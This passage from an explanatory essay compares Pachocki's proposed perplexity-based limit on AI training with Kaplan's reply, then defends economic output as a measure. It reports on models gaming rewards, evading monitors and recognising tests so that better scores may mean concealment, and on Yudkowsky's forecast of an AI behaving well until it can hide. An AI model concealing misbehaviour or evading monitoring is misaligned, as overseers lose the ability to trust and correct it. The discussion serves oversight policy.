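|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

The probabilities are geometric averages, assuming the logarithms are natural. Pachocki argues that this measure stays informative when ordinary tests become too easy, and that it works whether people or machines do the research. He thinks AI could produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. He proposes a shared limit that no company would pass until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as something to replace reading a model's written reasoning.

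The table also shows why it would be hard to choose a limit in advance. As Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, rewards the model for completing tasks and can greatly improve its abilities without lowering its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with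 scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so it didn't reflect most of the progress made in that time.

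Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around the limit. They could rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways if the tasks are badly designed. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, a problem from Anthropic's reply that Lorica (2026) mentions in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures. He would test finished models for overall capability and for the ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and place outside auditors in companies. He would also make companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. This combination would cover more of the ways AI could become dangerous, but it would be harder to turn into a single rule. Pachocki had already listed the missing second stage as a weakness of perplexity and proposed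 using other measurements with it, so the two disagree mainly about how far perplexity can be relied on.

Tests of whether an AI can evade monitors are especially relevant to Yudkowsky's forecast, in which a dangerous AI behaves well until it can hide completely. According to IT之家, Anthropic's larger recent models score better on automated tests for bad behaviour, but Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Better scores could therefore result from either better behaviour or better concealment.

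### Why keep an economic measure?

Every capability measure discussed here depends on company data, on tests that become less informative over time, or on estimates with wide margins of error. Output statistics are public, and official agencies compile them from the records of millions of firms. A developer can train a model to pass a test or hide its best model, but it can't easily fake the output of a country's factories and hospitals. Company revenue is also easier to inflate than GDP. If two AI firms each sell the other $10 billion of services as inputs to production, their combined revenue rises by $20 billion, but GDP doesn't change.

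Output also reflects abilities that computer tests may miss, such as repairing machines or running a building site. Kokotajlo accepts that output is concrete and easy to measure, but he thinks it is the wrong thing to measure and would give up some precision to measure the right one.

A sharp rise in growth would be strong evidence that decisive AI is near, but ordinary growth is only weak evidence that it is far off. Suppose you think decisive AI is equally likely to be two years away or much further off, and that growth would already have risen sharply with a probability of 40% in the first case and 2% in the second. If growth has risen sharply, the probability that decisive AI is two years away goes from 50% to 95%. If it has not, the probability falls only to 38%.

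More detailed economic data could give an earlier signal. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* uses the example of computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation would have shown this change, but total output would not. Figures for the leading country, working hours and electricity use could also show AI's effects before world output did.

Economic and capability measures can also guide different decisions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust workforce policy in response to observed changes in jobs and productivity, but base safety and security policy on what AI can do. A government can start retraining workers after the statistics have changed, but by then it may be unable to regain control of an AI system.
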